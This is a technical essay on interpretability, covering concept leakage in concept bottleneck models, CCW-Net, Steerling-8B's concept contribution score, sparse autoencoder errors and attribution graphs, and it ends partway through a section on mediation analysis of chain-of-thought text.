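Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the concepts can't separate them. But the model can learn to score fur slightly higher for cats and tail slightly higher for dogs. Suppose its second part then computes the log-odds of "cat" as 50 × (fur − tail):

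| Photograph | Fur | Tail | Log-odds of "cat" | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.91 | 0.83 | 4 | 98% |
| dog | 0.83 | 0.91 | −4 | 2% |

Every score is well above 0.5, so the concept accuracy is 100%. Replacing the dog with the cat raises the probability of "cat" by 0.96, and all of that increase passes through the concept layer. But a user who reads "fur: present, tail: present" for both animals can't tell from those labels why the answers differ.

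Correcting a concept score can also make the prediction wrong. If the user sets the fur score to 1 to confirm that the dog has fur, the log-odds of "cat" become 50 × (1 − 0.91) = 4.5, which is a probability of 99%.

Researchers can look for this problem by comparing inputs with identical concept labels. If the output depended only on whether each concept is present, it would not change between these inputs, but in this example it changes by 0.96. In a real model, some of the change could be legitimate, because a concept's score also reflects uncertainty about whether the concept is present. A tail half hidden behind a sofa, for example, might reasonably get a score of 0.6.

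### Evidence from trained models

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) traced leakage to the flexibility of "soft" concepts, scores between 0 and 1 instead of yes-or-no values. That year, Margeloiu and colleagues measured how much a single score could carry. They trained models to grade arthritis from knee x-rays using just one of ten concepts. When both parts of the model learned together, the typical error was between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept. A predictor given the concept's true value had an error between 0.59 and 0.80. Using all ten concepts lowered the jointly trained model's error only to 0.42, so one score carried almost as much useful information as ten.

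*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested models on artificial data whose concept labels contain no information about the class. A model that used soft concept scores still classified the data accurately, but accuracy fell to near 50%, as expected with uninformative labels, when the model used yes-or-no values.

On the bird photographs, Havasi and colleagues found that a soft model trained jointly, with little weight on the attributes, identified the species in 82.1% of the photographs but got all 112 attributes right in just 0.1%. A hard model, which passes on only yes-or-no values, identified the species in 79.5% and got every attribute right in 68.0%. Giving the jointly trained soft models the true attributes made their species predictions worse, because this erased the information in the scores.

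The attribute list was complete in this test, so leakage doesn't require a missing concept. A model that predicts each attribute separately can't represent that two attributes, such as fur and scales, exclude each other. Soft scores can make up for this by leaking information. When Havasi and colleagues predicted the attributes one after another, basing each prediction on the earlier ones, the hard model got 81.7% of the species right and all the attributes right on 81.4% of the photographs.

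They also proposed a completeness score for concept lists:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

I(y; c), the mutual information between the label y and the concepts c, is how much knowing the concepts reduces uncertainty about the label. The denominator is the reduction from knowing both the concepts and the photograph x. If the concepts remove 6 bits of uncertainty about the species, and adding the photograph raises this to 7.5, C is 6/7.5, or 0.8. A score of 1 means that the photograph adds no information about the label beyond what the concepts provide. Because C describes the concept list, a particular model can leak even when C is 1.

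Hard concepts may not fully prevent leakage, which *Promises and Pitfalls* warns may remain a problem in any form of concept representation. A yes-or-no value can't carry extra information in a decimal such as 0.83, but systematic errors across 112 of these values could still encode a species. Training the concept predictor only on concept labels removes any reward for such errors.

### Keeping only what the name covers

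Almudévar and colleagues explain leakage with a distinction from statistics. A concept's value is sufficient if it contains all the information about the concept, and minimal if it contains nothing else. Ordinary training rewards only sufficiency. A minimal value Z for concept C satisfies

I(Z; X | C) = 0,

which means that once we know the concept's label, its value reveals nothing more about the input X.

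To push models toward this, they add a training penalty for the squared difference between each concept's value and a target that depends only on the concept's label. The target for a yes-or-no concept is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, so the penalty pulls the crest value of every bird with a crest toward 3.

They measured leakage by choosing a property N that was not on the concept list and calculating

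[H(N | C) − H(N | C, Z)] / H(N),

where H is uncertainty, C now stands for all the concept labels and Z for all the concept values. The ratio is zero if the values reveal nothing about the property beyond what the labels do. One test used computer-generated scenes in which the task was to identify an object's shape:

| Model | Floor and wall color | Orientation | Shapes identified |
|---|---|---|---|
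| No concept layer | 45.5% | 42.7% | 100% |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 18.1% | 20.6% | 100% |
| Bottleneck with the strongest penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30.1% |

The concepts in this test contain little information about shape, yet the ordinary bottleneck identified every shape. The penalty removed the extra information, which also removed most of the accuracy. On the bird data, the strongest penalty lowered species accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5% and reduced the leakage ratio only from 3.8% to 2.4%.

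Orientation is irrelevant to the task, but the ordinary bottleneck's values still contained some information about it. A value can contain information that doesn't affect the output, so a leakage ratio doesn't measure how much the leaked information changes the output.

### Scoring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two scores. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) compares how much a concept's predicted value ĉ and its true label c reveal about the answer y:

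CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

In the cat and dog example, suppose both animals are equally common, so the uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. The true label for fur is always "present" and reveals 0 bits, while the score reveals the full 1 bit. The CTL for fur is therefore 1, the maximum. Interconcept leakage (ICL) similarly measures whether two concepts' values reveal more about each other than their labels do. Researchers average both measures over the concepts.

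These scores can reveal differences between models that are equally accurate. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on a set of artificial images, giving the concepts ten times as much weight in one as in the other. Both models got every concept and every answer right. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the model with more weight on the concepts stayed as accurate as a predictor trained on true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points below that level. Both leakage scores were higher for the model that lost accuracy. Across eight test settings, the correlation between CTL and this kind of accuracy loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

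Leakage was usually higher when researchers removed concepts from the list or when the final predictor was too simple for the task. Putting more weight on concept accuracy reduced leakage, but never to zero.

CTL can miss information that several scores encode together. Suppose a model gives half of the cats 0.91 for both fur and tail and the other half 0.83 for both. Half of the dogs get 0.91 for fur and 0.83 for tail, and the other half get the reverse. Neither score alone helps distinguish cats from dogs, so the CTL is zero, but the two together identify the animal perfectly. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses a definition that covers this case, I(y; ĉ | c), where ĉ and c now stand for all the concepts at once. However, mutual information is hard to estimate for many variables. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring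 Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the stability of such estimates depends on the classifier used to compute them.

A model can also have a low leakage score and still bypass its concepts completely. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.002 for ECBM, from one training run each. ECBM scores near zero because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Measuring the direct effect would detect this bypass but miss leakage in the ordinary bottleneck, so researchers need both measures.

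### Leakage that survives corrections

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage can be benign under two conditions. First, the extra information must supply what the task needs and the concepts lack. Second, each concept's own information must be in a separate component, so that correcting the concept leaves the rest intact. The cat and dog classifier fails the second condition, because correcting "fur" overwrites the information that identifies the animal.

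To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga uses the same kind of loss as Marcou and colleagues, which penalizes wrong answers that a model gives after all its concepts are corrected. With this loss, a bird model with 22 concepts and 500 unnamed numbers identified the species correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a bottleneck trained to avoid leakage. Correcting the bird model's concepts made it more accurate. On average, 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted inputs for each species were also among the bottleneck's top five, compared with 2.0 when it was trained without the added loss.

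This similarity doesn't show that the bypass is small. The 500 unnamed numbers could have a large combined effect even if few of them rank among the top five, and they could explain the model's higher accuracy.

Effective corrections can depend on leakage. In a concept embedding model, a correction selects one of the concept's two vectors. Parisini and colleagues found that the vector matching the true label sometimes contained more information about the answer than the other one. They found this on the bird data and one artificial dataset, but not on three others. Correcting a concept could then improve the answer partly by selecting a more informative vector, regardless of what the concept means.

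### The Causal Concept Wrapper Network

Rountree and colleagues address a related problem, in which a model's output depends on concepts that are absent from the input. Their Causal Concept Wrapper Network, or CCW-Net, adds a concept layer to a finished network and trains it so that the concepts that are present carry the effect. It works in three stages:

1. The finished network, whose weights stay frozen, turns the input into activations.
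2. A concept encoder turns these activations into one vector per concept. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, indicates whether the concept is present, and its direction can express how. For example, an autopilot's "climb" vector might have different directions for steep and gentle climbs.
3. An attention layer computes each output, such as a pitch command, from a weighted sum of the concept vectors.

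A zero vector adds nothing to the sum but still takes up some of the attention, so setting one concept to zero changes the weights of the others.

The network learns to produce the right outputs and detect the right concepts, and three more losses shape how the concepts affect the output. Suppose the pitch command is 0 when every vector is zero, 0.3 when only "lead pursuit" is on, and 0.5 when only "climb" is on.

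- The **necessity** loss replaces an absent concept's vector with one it might have if the concept were present, and penalizes any change in the output. A separate model generates these replacement vectors.
- The **sufficiency** loss requires the separate contributions of the present concepts to add up to the expert's output. If both concepts are present and the expert's command is 0.8, the loss is zero.
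- The **independence** loss requires all the vectors together to have the same effect as the sum of their separate contributions. If both together give 0.9, the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01.

An optional fourth loss prevents one present concept from carrying almost the whole effect.

The independence loss makes the contributions easier to read, but it discourages rules that combine concepts, such as "cardinal if there is a crest and red plumage". The necessity loss makes sense for concepts that exclude each other, as they do in the autopilot. It conflicts with the normal use of other concepts, since adding a crest to a bird without one should sometimes change the predicted species. Rountree and colleagues used none of these losses on the bird data.

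In CCW-Net, the new attention layer receives only the concept vectors, so there is no direct effect on its output. This does not hold for the output of the original, frozen network, which may use activations that the concept vectors leave out. If the original network continues to fly the aircraft, the explanation describes a different model that learned the same task.

### Dividing the effect among concepts

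Rountree and colleagues use Vansteelandt and Daniel's interventional effects to split the total effect into a direct effect, an indirect effect for each concept and a joint remainder. They estimate the indirect effects in the autopilot as follows:

1. They select two sets of flight situations whose labels differ by one swap, such as lead pursuit for lag pursuit while the aircraft climbs in both.
2. For a given test situation, they draw similar situations from each set, with closer matches more likely.
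3. They fill the concept layer with vectors from the first set's matches, then switch to the second set's vectors one concept at a time and record how the output changes. The two swapped concepts change together, because real situations always have exactly one of them.
4. They repeat this in every possible order and average the results.

Averaging over the orders splits an interaction between two concepts evenly. As with the AND and OR models, the result therefore doesn't show whether the concepts need each other or can replace each other.

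A more serious limitation of the reported shares is that, in the autopilot, each concept's share comes only from comparisons in which its own label stays the same. For example, the effect of "lead pursuit" is how far its vector moves the output when a climb becomes a dive. The aircraft is in lead pursuit both times, so the vector must contain something besides the presence of lead pursuit. This could be a useful detail about the pursuit or leaked information about the climb. The shares leave out both the effect of the swapped concepts themselves and the joint remainder.

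In the driving task, exactly one of the concepts "straight", "left" and "right" is present, so its label changes in every comparison. The present concept then gets credit for the whole effect of the swap, including the part due to the concept that replaces it.

### How much of the effect do the present concepts carry?

The table gives the share of the effect carried by concepts labeled present, averaged over ten training runs:

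| Task | CCW-Net with causal losses | CCW-Net without them | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% (earlier wrapper) |
| Driving | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% (earlier wrapper) |
| Birds | not tested | 91.3% | 41.6% (standard bottleneck) |

Most of the improvement comes from the architecture. In aircraft control, it accounts for 38.1 points of the 44.5-point improvement from the earlier wrapper to the full CCW-Net. Adding the causal losses to the earlier wrapper raised its share only from 50.0% to 51.7%. In the driving task, the intervals with and without the losses overlap, so the small difference in results could be due to chance.

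The architecture has this effect partly because training shrinks the vectors of absent concepts toward zero. The bird test sets attributes to "absent", which hardly changes anything if an absent attribute's vector is already close to zero. CCW-Net's absent attributes accounted for the other 8.7% of the effect.

The standard bottleneck's 41.6% is also less alarming than it seems. An average test photograph had only about 7 of the 112 attributes, so an even spread would give the present attributes about 6% of the effect. On average, a present attribute moved the output roughly ten times as much as an absent one. Some of the effect through absent attributes could come from ordinary mistakes, since 97.7% accuracy means about 2.6 wrong attributes per photograph. If the model wrongly detects a crest, setting the crest to "absent" will change its output even if the crest score carries no unnamed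 information.

The score of an absent concept can legitimately affect a prediction. The lack of a crest is good evidence against a cardinal, and a low but nonzero score can reflect reasonable doubt about a bird whose head is partly hidden. The bird test sets the scores of absent concepts to zero, so it doesn't measure evidence from scores that are already zero, and it treats the effect of low nonzero scores as a fault.

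CCW-Net may also do worse on new bird photographs, because the frozen network had already trained on about 80% of the test photographs. This overlap could help explain why CCW-Net detected 99.6% of the attributes correctly.

Wrong concept labels weakened the link between present concepts and the output. When Rountree and colleagues corrupted 10% of the labels, the present concepts' share fell from 97.3% to 71.6% in aircraft control, while accuracy on the pursuit concepts fell only from 96.4% to 96.2%. In driving, the share fell from 75.3% to 61.8%. This is probably because, with wrong labels in the training data, the best estimate for an absent concept is no longer zero, so its vector keeps some length and can carry information.

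The starting shares in this test differ from those in the table above, although both use the same weighted average. The noise test used a wider concept encoder and, for driving, 16 numbers per concept instead of one. The larger driving model had a smaller error (0.0025 instead of 0.042), but less of its effect passed through the present concept.

Reducing the autopilot's concept vectors from 16 numbers each to one also raised its error from 0.12 to 0.41. Much of the information it needs to fly is therefore about how a concept is expressed, or unrelated to the concept. No loss limits a vector's direction to what the concept's name covers, so an auditor can't tell from a large share for "climb" what the "climb" vector contains.

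Rountree and colleagues tested this more directly by adding a placebo concept to the autopilot. Without the causal losses, the placebo carried 98.2% of the effect, although the model still detected the real concepts as accurately as before. The losses reduced the placebo's share to 28.2%.

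## How much of a language model's output do labeled features carry?

The concept models described so far have a few hundred named concepts at most. A language model needs far more, because it can write about almost anything. Some researchers build tens of thousands of concepts into a language model during training, while others fit features to a trained model and then label them. Either way, part of the model's activations has no label. Most published figures measure the size of that part, which can differ greatly from how much of a response depends on it.

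### Concepts built in during training

The company Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, with a concept layer from the start of its training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. The model uses diffusion, which means it fills in masked words instead of always writing the next one. Before training it, the researchers compiled 33,732 named concepts covering topics, tone and other traits. A separate model then labeled the passages of the training text with these concepts.

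At each position in a text, the model computes a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. The concept layer comes after all the transformer layers and writes h as a sum of three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

- The **named** part, k̂, multiplies each concept's activation, a number between 0 and 1, by a direction that the model has learned for that concept, and adds up the results.
- The **discovered** part, û, does the same for 101,196 further concepts that the model learned without labels.
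- The **residual**, ε, is whatever the other two parts leave out.

In the finished model, only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest discovered ones enter the sum at any position.

The last step is linear. The logit of a word y is the dot product of h with a list of weights for that word, W_y, so the logit splits in the same way:

logit of y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

For example, if the concept "birds" has an activation of 0.5 and its direction has a dot product of 4 with the weights for "cardinal", the concept adds 2 to the logit of "cardinal".

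This split is exact, but it would be exact for any set of concepts. The residual is h minus the other two parts, so the three always add up to h. If someone replaced every concept's direction with a random one, the residual would change to make up the difference. The split's exactness is therefore not evidence that the model relies on its concepts. The residual bypasses the concepts, although Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes the design as forcing every prediction through human-interpretable concepts.

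### The concept contribution score

Madsen and colleagues measure the model's reliance on its concept layer with a score they call concept contribution:

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

The score is an average over predictions on text the model had not seen. It was 0.876 for the base model and 0.893 after further training to follow instructions. Extrapolating from smaller models by training compute alone had predicted 0.915 for the base model, while a formula that treated model size and amount of data separately had predicted 0.844.

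To measure how much the residual helps, the researchers trained two one-billion-parameter models, one with a residual and one without. The model without a residual has a concept contribution of 1 by construction. But it scored only about 0.31 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four continuations, while the other model scored about 0.36. Guessing gives 0.25, so leaving out the residual reduced the model's advantage over guessing by almost half. The researchers therefore kept the residual in Steerling-8B.

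Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing the residual from the finished model did much less damage, with only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two results are compatible because the finished model had the residual available while it learned, and training with dropout, which randomly removes values from the residual, had prepared it for the loss. Multiple-choice scores also change only when the model's top-ranked answer changes.

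Neither test isolates the named concepts, because both leave the discovered concepts in place. The contribution score has the same limitation, so with a score of 0.876, the named concepts' own share could be anything from zero to 0.876.

The discovered concepts are closer to a second residual than their name suggests. Their training target is h minus the part that correctly labeled named concepts would supply, so they learn to reproduce whatever the named concepts miss. In another test on one-billion-parameter models, Madsen and colleagues found a contribution of about 0.90 with a full table of directions for the discovered concepts and about 0.80 with a compressed one. The named concepts matched their labels equally well in both models, so a better score can come from a larger unnamed part.

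Many discovered concepts may deserve a name. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) labels them from the words each one promotes most. One promotes British spellings, another promotes words for "you" in six languages, and a third responds to broken Unicode. On a measure of coherence, discovered concepts mostly scored between 0.20 and 0.30 and named ones between 0.35 and 0.45, though the two distributions overlapped considerably. But these labels are interpretations made after training, like those of sparse-autoencoder features, so reporting the named, discovered and residual shares separately would be more informative.

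Even separate shares for the named and discovered parts would become more arbitrary the more the two parts overlap. Instruction training raised the contribution score, but it also raised a measure of linear dependence between the parts from 1.55 to 2.86.

### Large contributions that cancel

The score adds absolute values, so it can be high even when the concepts contribute little to the result on net. Suppose the named concepts add 4 to a word's logit, the discovered concepts subtract 3 and the residual adds 1. The score is (4 + 3)/(4 + 3 + 1) = 0.875, almost exactly Steerling-8B's average. The logit is 2, however, and half of it comes from the residual.

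Cancellation within a part has the opposite effect. The formula adds the concepts together before taking the absolute value, so if one named concept adds 10 and another subtracts 9.9, the named part counts as only 0.1, even though both concepts are very active.

A logit also has little meaning by itself, because adding the same amount to every word's logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the concepts add 5 to both "cardinal" and "sparrow", while the residual adds 1 to "cardinal" and subtracts 1 from "sparrow". The score is 5/6, or 83%, for each word, yet the log-odds of 2 for "cardinal" over "sparrow" come entirely from the residual. Applying the split to the difference between two logits would be better.

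### Turning the split into a direct effect

The contribution score describes one output at a time. A direct effect compares two inputs, and the part of the model that contributes most to each output may hardly change between them. Suppose a model fills in the last word of "The bird with the brown cap is a …" and "The bird with the red crest is a …". The table splits the log-odds of "cardinal" over "sparrow" and applies the formula for the score to them:

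| Prompt | Named | Discovered | Residual | Log-odds | Contribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brown cap | 4.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 | 90% |
| red crest | 4.5 | −3.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 89% |
| change | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | |

The score is about 90% for both prompts, but half of the response to the changed prompt comes through the residual. The named concepts carry 0.5 of the response's 4 points, so the other 87.5% bypasses them.

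Researchers would compute this for Steerling-8B by running the red-crest prompt and replacing its named part with the one from the brown-cap prompt. In the example, the log-odds become 4.0 − 3.5 + 1.0 = 1.5, so the natural direct effect is 1.5 − (−2.0) = 3.5 and the total indirect effect is 0.5.

The residual has to keep its value from the red-crest prompt during this replacement. If the software recalculated the residual as h minus the other parts, the sum would equal the original h again, undoing the change. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* describes a similar operation that removes a concept's contribution at the concept layer. A mediation analysis would replace the contribution with its baseline value instead of deleting it.

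There is no mediated interaction when the output measure is log-odds, because the model only adds the three parts together after this point. Swapping the baseline prompt therefore changes only the sign of the direct effect. Placing the concepts so late in the model keeps the analysis simple but also limits what the concepts can explain. If earlier layers compute that 27 + 64 is 91, a named concept such as "arithmetic" could raise the logits of all numbers, while the preference for 91 over 81 comes through the other two parts. Researchers would then measure a small bypass when comparing "91" with "cardinal" and a large one when comparing it with "81".

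The effect also covers only a single prediction. Each word a model writes becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so a small change at one position can alter the rest of the text.

Madsen and colleagues changed concepts by steering, adding a concept's direction to the hidden states in several layers. Another language model then rated, from 0 to 2, how strongly the resulting text expressed the concept. The average rating over 72 randomly chosen concepts was 0.03 without steering and 1.07 with it. After a training stage that included steering, the average with steering rose to 1.25.

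This shows that the directions can influence what the model writes but, as with denoising, not how much of an ordinary response depends on them. The added direction also passes through later transformer layers, so it can affect the output without going through the concept's own activation. Before the practice, some less common concepts never became active, no matter how strongly the researchers steered.

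### The error that a sparse autoencoder leaves

A sparse autoencoder, the usual tool for models without built-in concepts, writes an activation x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε,

where each v is the direction of a feature, each f is that feature's value for the current text, and b is a constant. Most of the values are zero. The error, ε, is the difference between the real activation and its reconstruction.

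In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from features instead of attention heads. They fitted autoencoders to the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and to the output of each attention and feed-forward block. The autoencoders' reconstruction errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations. The researchers included each error as a node in the circuit, so that the features and errors add up exactly to the original activations and the model's output doesn't change. This also let them measure an error's indirect effect in the same way as a feature's.

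They tested the circuits on subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should give "does" a higher probability than "do". To evaluate a circuit, they replaced every node outside it with that node's average value and measured how much of the correct verb's advantage remained. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than the model with every node set to its average value.

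Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to reach half. But the feature circuits included error nodes. When Marks and colleagues removed all the error nodes in the residual stream, performance dropped severely, and adding more features could not fully restore it. Removing the error nodes of the attention and feed-forward blocks did less damage, which makes sense because everything one layer passes to the next goes through the residual stream.

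The features were also necessary, since removing only a few of the circuit's nodes eliminated the model's performance even with every error node left in place. The behavior therefore resembles the earlier AND model, and the two losses can't both be shares of one total.

A circuit that people can read may also be much less complete than the best one. For agreement across a clause such as "that the managers like", the researchers chose a circuit of 86 nodes so that they could label each one by hand. The circuit scored 0.21, even though it showed a plausible procedure in which the model detects whether the subject is singular or plural and carries this information past the end of the clause.

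These experiments replace nodes with averages, so they don't measure a natural direct effect. To measure one at a single layer, researchers would run the changed prompt, set every feature to its value from the baseline prompt and leave the error unchanged. If they do this at every word in the residual stream, the change in the prompt can affect the output only through the error, and the resulting change in output is the natural direct effect. They would also need to leave features without a trustworthy label at their changed values, so that the effect of those features counts toward the bypass.

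### What the error contains

The error could contain features that the autoencoder hasn't learned yet, or something that no list of features would capture. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate these possibilities in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear function to predict the error from the original activation. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. They call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

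Linear error seems to contain more of the missing features than nonlinear error does. When Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each, the one for linear error left 54% of the variance in its data unexplained, compared with 59% for nonlinear error. Its features also scored about five percentage points higher on an automated test of how easy they were to explain. Both differences are modest.

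Making an autoencoder larger mainly reduces the linear error. When the number of available features grew but the number active at once did not, the nonlinear error in the middle layers stayed about the same. Larger autoencoders also did poorly on mostly the same words as smaller ones. If this pattern continues, adding features will shrink the bypass but not eliminate it.

Both kinds of error, including the nonlinear kind, affect the model's output. When the researchers put an autoencoder's reconstruction back into the model, its predictions became worse. Restoring either kind of error repaired the damage roughly in proportion to that error's size.

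Engels and colleagues also describe a debate about whether these errors are unusually harmful. An earlier study found that a reconstruction error damages a model's predictions more than a random change of the same size. Later studies found no such difference when they compared the error with a change that was not in a random direction but in the direction between two real activations. A change in such a direction is more likely to affect something the model uses, which would explain both results.

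### Why a small error can have a large effect

Autoencoder training mainly rewards accurate reconstruction, whereas a direct effect depends on how later layers use each part of the activation. Suppose an activation has two parts, p and q, and the output is 0.1p + 5q. Between two prompts, p changes by 10 and q by 1. An autoencoder that captures p and misses q explains 100 of the 101 units of squared change, or 99%. But the output changes by 1 through p and by 5 through q, so the reconstruction error carries 83% of the change in output.

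Conversely, if later layers ignored q, an error ten times as large would have no effect. An auditor therefore can't determine the size of the bypass from the percentage of variance explained, although a smaller error leaves less room for one.

Small losses can also compound when researchers keep only the features at every layer. If the features passed on 85% of an effect at each of six layers and the rest was lost, only 0.85⁶, or about 38%, would reach the output. An autoencoder that looks adequate at one layer may therefore be inadequate for an explanation that spans the whole model.

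### Attribution graphs

Researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to show how features at different layers affect each other on a single prompt. The nodes are the input words, the features active on that prompt, the possible output words and the errors. Each edge is an estimate of how much one node contributes to a later one.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on errors. The replacement score is the share of input-to-output paths, weighted by strength, that pass only through features. The completeness score is the share of incoming edges that start at a feature or an input word instead of an error, where edges count more when they lead into nodes with more influence on the output.

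Suppose an output word gets 70% of its input from features and 30% from errors, and those features get 80% of their input from the input words and 20% from errors. The replacement score is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. The completeness score gives the output word a weight of 1 and the features a combined weight of 0.7, so it is (0.7 + 0.7 × 0.8)/1.7 = 74%. The completeness score is higher because it gives partial credit to paths that start at an error but pass through a feature.

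Both scores use the sizes of the edges but not their signs, so contributions that cancel can mislead here, as they can in Steerling-8B's score. Each score also describes only one prompt. An error node has no incoming edges, so the graph treats the error as a fixed input, although in the model it changes with the prompt.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, shows that predicting the result of an intervention from such graphs can go badly wrong. Li used small Pythia models and autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of features active, for example the 16 with the highest scores out of 32,768. A feature just below the cutoff has a value of zero, but a slight increase in its score can make that value jump well above zero.

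The standard graph assumes that the same features stay active, but when Li zeroed one feature, the set of active features at the next layer changed in 74–89% of cases, depending on the pair of autoencoders. In the main pair, the graph's predictions of the new feature values had a median error of 0.739, where 0 is exact and 1 is the error from predicting no change. Recalculating which features pass the cutoff reduced the error to 0.121.

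The corrected graph predicted the features more accurately than the standard graph but predicted the output less accurately. Li inserted the predicted feature values into the model, left the reconstruction error as it was before the intervention, and measured the model's preference for the right verb form. The corrected graph's predictions were off by an average of 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph. Predicting no change would have given an average error of 0.237 logits.

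The error term explains this result. The features that switched on or off produced a typical change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real change in the activation, and a simultaneous change in the error canceled the excess. Suppose the activation moves by 1 in some direction, where the features contribute 1.5 and the error contributes −0.5. If the output depends linearly on that direction, the features mediate 150% of the effect and the bypass is −50%. If the error is frozen, as in Li's test, the activation moves by 1.5 instead of 1.

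A test across two blocks of the model gave a similar result. Li predicted the features at a third layer by passing only the change in features through the middle layer. The standard graph had an error of 0.884, and the corrected graph had an error of 0.999, almost the same as predicting no change. Passing the whole change in the activation through the middle layer reduced the error to 0.053. The activation therefore contained information needed to predict the later features that was missing from the middle layer's features.

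These figures shouldn't be applied directly to every attribution graph. The largest model had 160 million parameters, and much of the problem comes from the fixed number of active features. In a pair of autoencoders that keep every feature with a positive score, the standard graph's error was only 0.075.

A graph also depends on the random numbers used to start an autoencoder's training. Li trained autoencoders from different starting points and tried to reconstruct one autoencoder's graph by combining features from another's. Using all of the other graph's features recovered 85% of the graph, measured by squared size, but using just the active ones recovered only 47%. Retraining the autoencoder could therefore give an auditor a noticeably different list of causes, without any change to the language model.

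### When the label doesn't match the feature

Knowing that a feature has a large effect on the output helps an auditor only if the label describes what the feature does. In the automated test that Engels and colleagues used, a language model explained each feature from the texts that activate it most, then predicted whether the feature would be active on other texts. A label can pass this test without describing how the feature affects the output.

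Labels based on output words have the opposite weakness, since they don't describe which inputs activate the feature. Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate how well the labels of Steerling-8B's named concepts match the words those concepts promote. The average for the base model was 3.77 out of 5, a fairly good match, but the ratings cover only the words each concept promotes most.

A concept can also make other words less likely. Steerling-8B has a concept for academic and commercial publishing, and subtracting its direction from the output made words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely. In ordinary use, the concept must therefore make those words less likely, an effect its label doesn't indicate. Madsen and colleagues changed their suppression method so that it no longer promotes such words, but the concept's contribution to the logits still includes negative values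 for them.

The training labels are also less precise than the activations they supervise. During most of training, a label applied to a whole passage without marking which words expressed the concept, and the model could satisfy it by activating the concept at any masked position. Leakage is also possible, as in Madsen and colleagues' example of a "sports" concept that encodes gender too. The calculated contribution of "sports" would be correct, but some of it would come from gender.

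Imperfect labels can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize professions from data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced test data, its answers matched the profession 61.9% of the time and gender 87.4% of the time. A person then examined the features in the classifier's circuit, and the researchers removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. Its accuracy rose to 88.5%, and its answers matched gender only 54.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The person's reading of those features must have been largely right, at least for telling gender from profession.

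## What if the concepts are written out as text?

Many language models write down intermediate results before they answer. A model that grades chemistry exams may fill in a checklist, and one that predicts a program's output may list the value of each variable line by line. Others write a chain of thought, free text in which they work toward an answer. People read this text as an explanation, so we can treat it as the mediator and ask how much of the change in the answer passes through it when the prompt changes.

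A concept layer has a fixed list of concepts, and in most designs the same input always gives them the same values. Text is open-ended, so nobody knows in advance what it will mention. The model also usually samples each word from its predicted probabilities, so one prompt can lead to many different texts. But text is easy to replace. Anyone can edit a checklist, or paste the reasoning written for one prompt after a different prompt, without editing the activations directly. The prompt is the side path, because the model still has access to it when it answers.

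### Crossing prompts with reasoning

Suppose a multiple-choice question comes either alone or with the hint "A professor thinks the answer is B". The estimate takes three steps:

1. Give the model the question without the hint and save its reasoning.
2. Give it the question with the hint and save that reasoning too.
3. Put each text after each prompt and record the probability that the model answers B.

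The results might be:

| Prompt | Reasoning written for | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| no hint | no hint | 0.10 |
| hint | no hint | 0.25 |
| no hint | hint | 0.45 |
| hint | hint | 0.80 |

The total effect of the hint is 0.70, the sum of a natural direct effect of 0.15, a pure indirect effect of 0.35 and a mediated interaction of 0.20. The share of the effect that passes through the text is therefore 50% if the interaction is excluded and 79% if it is included.

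If the saved text ends with "So the answer is B", the model may copy the letter, and the indirect effect will be large regardless of the earlier steps. If the reasoning mentions the professor, pasting it after the hint-free prompt also brings the hint back.

Because the model samples its reasoning, each row of the table should be an average over many texts. For a prompt p and reasoning written for a prompt q, the average is

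Σ P(c | q) × P(B | p, c),

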